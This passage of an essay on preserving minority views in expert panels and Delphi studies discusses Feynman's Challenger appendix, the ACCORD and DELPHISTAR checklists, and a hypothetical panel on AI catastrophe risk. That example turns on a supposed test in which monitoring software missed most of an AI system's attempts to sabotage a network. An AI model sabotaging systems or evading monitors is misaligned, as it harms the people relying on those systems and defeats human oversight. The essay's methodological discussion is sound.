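| A median for each group | How far apart the camps are, in a single line | It hides differences within a camp and depends on how the analyst drew the boundary |
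| A minority statement | The argument and the evidence | It takes up space, and a good writer may sway readers beyond the merits |
| An attributed footnote | Who objects, beside the sentence in question | There is little room for reasons, and the objector gives up anonymity |

A minority statement is a signed or attributed text in a report that records a view the report does not adopt. Only this format reliably preserves the reasons for dissent, so it matters most when a dissenter has evidence that others lack. Group medians are best for a reader who has only thirty seconds. There is no good reason to use only one format, since a page of medians can refer readers to an appendix with the statements and distributions.

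The best-known minority statement on a technical risk is probably the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, had threatened to take his name off the report. He wrote in the appendix that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

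NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which was much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'. But Feynman's appendix would have been worth printing even if the shuttle had never failed again, because it showed who held each view and let readers check the managers' figure against the record of other rockets. Readers would have learned almost nothing from a geometric mean of the two extremes, about 1 in 3,200.

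### An invented panel of 40

In a hypothetical example, a government asks 40 experts for the probability that AI will cause at least a million deaths by 2050. In the first round, 28 answer close to 1% and 12 close to 20%. The median is about 1%, and the mean is about (28 × 1% + 12 × 20%) / 40 = 6.7%.

The organisers circulate everyone's reasons. One of the 12 participants has described a test in which monitoring software missed most of an AI system's attempts to sabotage a computer network. In the second round, six people change their answers and say why. Nobody changes their answer in the third round, so the organisers stop.

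| | Near 1% | Near 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 28 | 12 |
| Learned about the monitoring test | −3 | +3 |
| Had misread the deadline as 2100 | +2 | −2 |
| Moved because most others disagreed | +1 | −1 |
| Last round | 28 | 12 |

The mean is still 6.7%, although two people who were in the group near 20% by mistake have left it and three people with a reason for their estimate have joined. Anyone who compared only the first and last histograms would conclude that the exercise had been a waste of time. The organisers can also report that if the person who followed the majority had not moved, the split would be 27 to 13 and the mean 7.2%.

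The other 25 people who began near 1% read about the test too. They think its monitors were out of date, and that companies will improve them before AI systems become dangerous. So the organisers ask everyone about monitoring. Both groups put the probability of catastrophe at about 40% if monitoring fails and close to zero if it works. But the 28 put the chance that it will fail at 2.5%, and the 12 put it at 50%. Since 2.5% × 40% = 1% and 50% × 40% = 20%, this one crux accounts for the whole disagreement.

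The government could repeat the test with current monitors. Suppose both groups agree beforehand that the monitors have an 80% chance of missing many attempts if monitoring is going to fail, and a 10% chance if it is going to work. Each group would then multiply its odds of failure by eight if the monitors miss many attempts, and by 20% / 90%, or about 0.22, if they don't.

| | The 28 | The 12 | Mean |
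|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Monitors miss many attempts | 7% | 36% | 15% |
| Monitors catch nearly all | 0.2% | 7% | 2% |

After a bad result, the ratio between the two groups' estimates would shrink from 20 to about 5, but the gap would grow from 19 percentage points to about 29. The test is still worth running because it would change both estimates substantially.

The minister might read this half-page:

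> Of the 40 experts on our panel, 28 put the probability that AI will cause at least a million deaths by 2050 at about 1%, and 12 put it at about 20%. We invited people from every major school of thought, so these numbers do not show how opinion divides in the field as a whole. The two groups disagree about monitoring. Both expect serious danger if companies fail to detect harmful behaviour by AI systems, and very little if they succeed. The 12 cite a test in which monitors missed most attempts at sabotage. The 28 think those monitors were out of date and expect better ones in time. A new test with current monitors would take about a year. A bad result would raise the two estimates to about 7% and 36%, and a good one would lower them to about 0.2% and 7%. We advise adopting any safeguard that is worth adopting even if the probability is only 1%. For choices that depend on which group is right,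 the average estimate is 6.7%, though no panellist holds that view. Six experts changed their answers, three because of the test, two because they had misread the question, and one because most others disagreed. A statement by the minority and a reply by the majority follow.

Real panels are messier, and resolving even the best cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would probably have closed little of the gap between the groups. A half-page on a real panel might have to report that the groups disagree about monitoring, how fast AI will improve and how far to trust long arguments, and that nobody knows how much each contributes to the gap. The minister would still learn more from that than from the figure of 6.7%.

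### Which statements to admit

If anyone can add a statement to a report, some people will use the space to advertise a product or repeat a slogan. Panels could require each statement to include:

- a written argument of no more than, say, 400 words;
- the evidence it relies on, or a description of that evidence if it is confidential;
- an observation that would change the writer's mind, and a date by which somebody could make it.

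The rule requires a date because a dissenter could otherwise write "I would worry less if AI caused no disasters for a century", which names an observation but carries no risk of being proved wrong soon. Some honest dissenters will struggle with this rule, since the most important evidence about extinction may come too late to be useful. They could name a smaller observation and state how much it should shift their estimate.

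The majority should meet the same requirements. If the 28 can't say what would raise their 1%, readers ought to know.

The majority shouldn't decide whether a statement follows the rules. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* cites findings that people generally think their own judgements are less prone to bias than their opponents'. Whoever decides should therefore check only whether a statement contains the required parts, and leave its merits to a reply of the same length. This would let in some weak arguments, but publishing a weak argument with a good reply seems a smaller problem than giving an editor the power to reject strong arguments as weak, especially when the half-page also tells readers how many people hold each view. The report should state how many statements the organisers turned away and why.

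Length is easier to control because dissenters who make the same argument can share one statement. Even a panel of 40 would rarely need more than three or four statements, and a panel that needed ten would be too divided for a consensus report.

Anonymity is harder to settle, because signing a statement makes its author accountable, but an employee of an AI company may not be able to sign anything. The organisers could know her name and publish only a description, such as "a panellist who tests AI systems for a developer". In a small field the description may still identify her, so she should approve the wording. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends naming participants who consent, and panellists could give or refuse that consent for each statement.

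Confidential evidence is even harder to report, and the tenth expert's unpublished safety test may be confidential. If her employer allows it, two people whom both camps trust could examine the results and confirm in the report that they exist and support what she says. Otherwise, readers can learn from the statement only that she has seen results she can't show. That is weak evidence because anyone could say it, but a government would know which document to ask for.

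### What the reporting guidelines require

Two recent checklists tell authors what to disclose about studies like these. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, list 35 items for any study in biomedicine that seeks consensus. Several would help readers look for lost dissent:

| ACCORD item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| M10 | How they worded the questions, and whether panellists could or had to explain their answers |
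| M12 | The definition of consensus and the reason for it |
| M17 | What feedback panellists saw, including whether it contained comments |
| M18 | Who was anonymous to whom |
| R3 | How many panellists took part in each step, and the response rate |
| R5 | Which items the organisers changed or removed, when and why |
| D1 | Limitations, which may include feedback that biased the answers |

None of ACCORD's 35 items requires authors to describe minority views. Authors can satisfy item R4, which covers the final outcome, by reporting only a mean or median. They can also satisfy R3 without reporting whether the people who left had answered differently from those who stayed. A study could therefore comply fully with ACCORD and still leave out the tenth expert's safety test.

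ACCORD's own development is a better model than its checklist in this respect. Gattrell and colleagues used a Delphi panel with a threshold of 80%. A proposed item on the role of patients and the public got 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third, so it failed. Panellists had commented that it mattered for some topics and not for others. The steering committee voted 11 to 0 to put it back, and it is in the final list as item M5.

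Gattrell and colleagues published the votes, quoted several of the objections and explained why they overruled the panel, so a reader who thinks the panel was right has the evidence to argue the point. This makes the decision look less like an abuse, even though panellists did not attend the final meetings and, as Gattrell and colleagues suggest, the item might have been lost if they had.

Niederberger and colleagues developed the other checklist, DELPHISTAR, for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. They object to defining the Delphi method by its search for consensus, and intend their checklist to cover policy and argument-based versions too. They started with 65 possible items and kept the 38 that at least 75% of their panel rated 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. The final items cover why the organisers stopped, whether groups received different feedback, whether the organisers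 analysed groups separately, and how they handled dissent and unclear results. The item on dissent goes further than anything in ACCORD, although authors could satisfy it by writing that they excluded the disputed statements.

It's too early to tell whether either checklist will change much. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes both as so new that nobody knows how widely researchers will adopt them. Niederberger and colleagues report that CREDES, an earlier guideline from palliative care, did not fundamentally improve reporting. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* gives a rationale for every item, which may help. But Gattrell and colleagues intended ACCORD only for health research, so the organisers of an AI panel would have to adopt it voluntarily and add the missing items on dissent themselves.

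### Tested and untested measures

The evidence for these measures is very uneven:

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Circulating reasons as well as averages | Several experiments, with mixed results for accuracy |
| Private estimates before and after discussion | Tested on questions with known answers, as part of the IDEA protocol |
| Looking for cruxes | One project on AI risk with 22 participants, whose views barely changed |
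| Publishing counts and ranges | Experiments on readers, apparently none about AI risk |
| Policy, disaggregative and argument-based Delphi | Used in real studies, but apparently never compared with ordinary Delphi on whether well-founded minority views survive |
| Asking for the cause of each revision | Researchers have asked in health surveys, but not to test whether it protects dissent |
| Admission rules for minority statements | Only proposed |

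Researchers could fill these gaps before 2050 with an experiment. They could recruit 40 panels of ten people, ask them forecasting questions that will be resolved within months, and give one member of each panel a true, relevant fact that the others lack. Half of the panels would follow an ordinary Delphi procedure. The other half would write down their reasons, record what caused each revision, and include minority statements in their reports. New readers would then make their own forecasts after seeing only the final reports. If the fact reached readers from 15 of the 20 reports in one group and four of the 20 in the other, the organisers of AI assessments would know which procedure to use.
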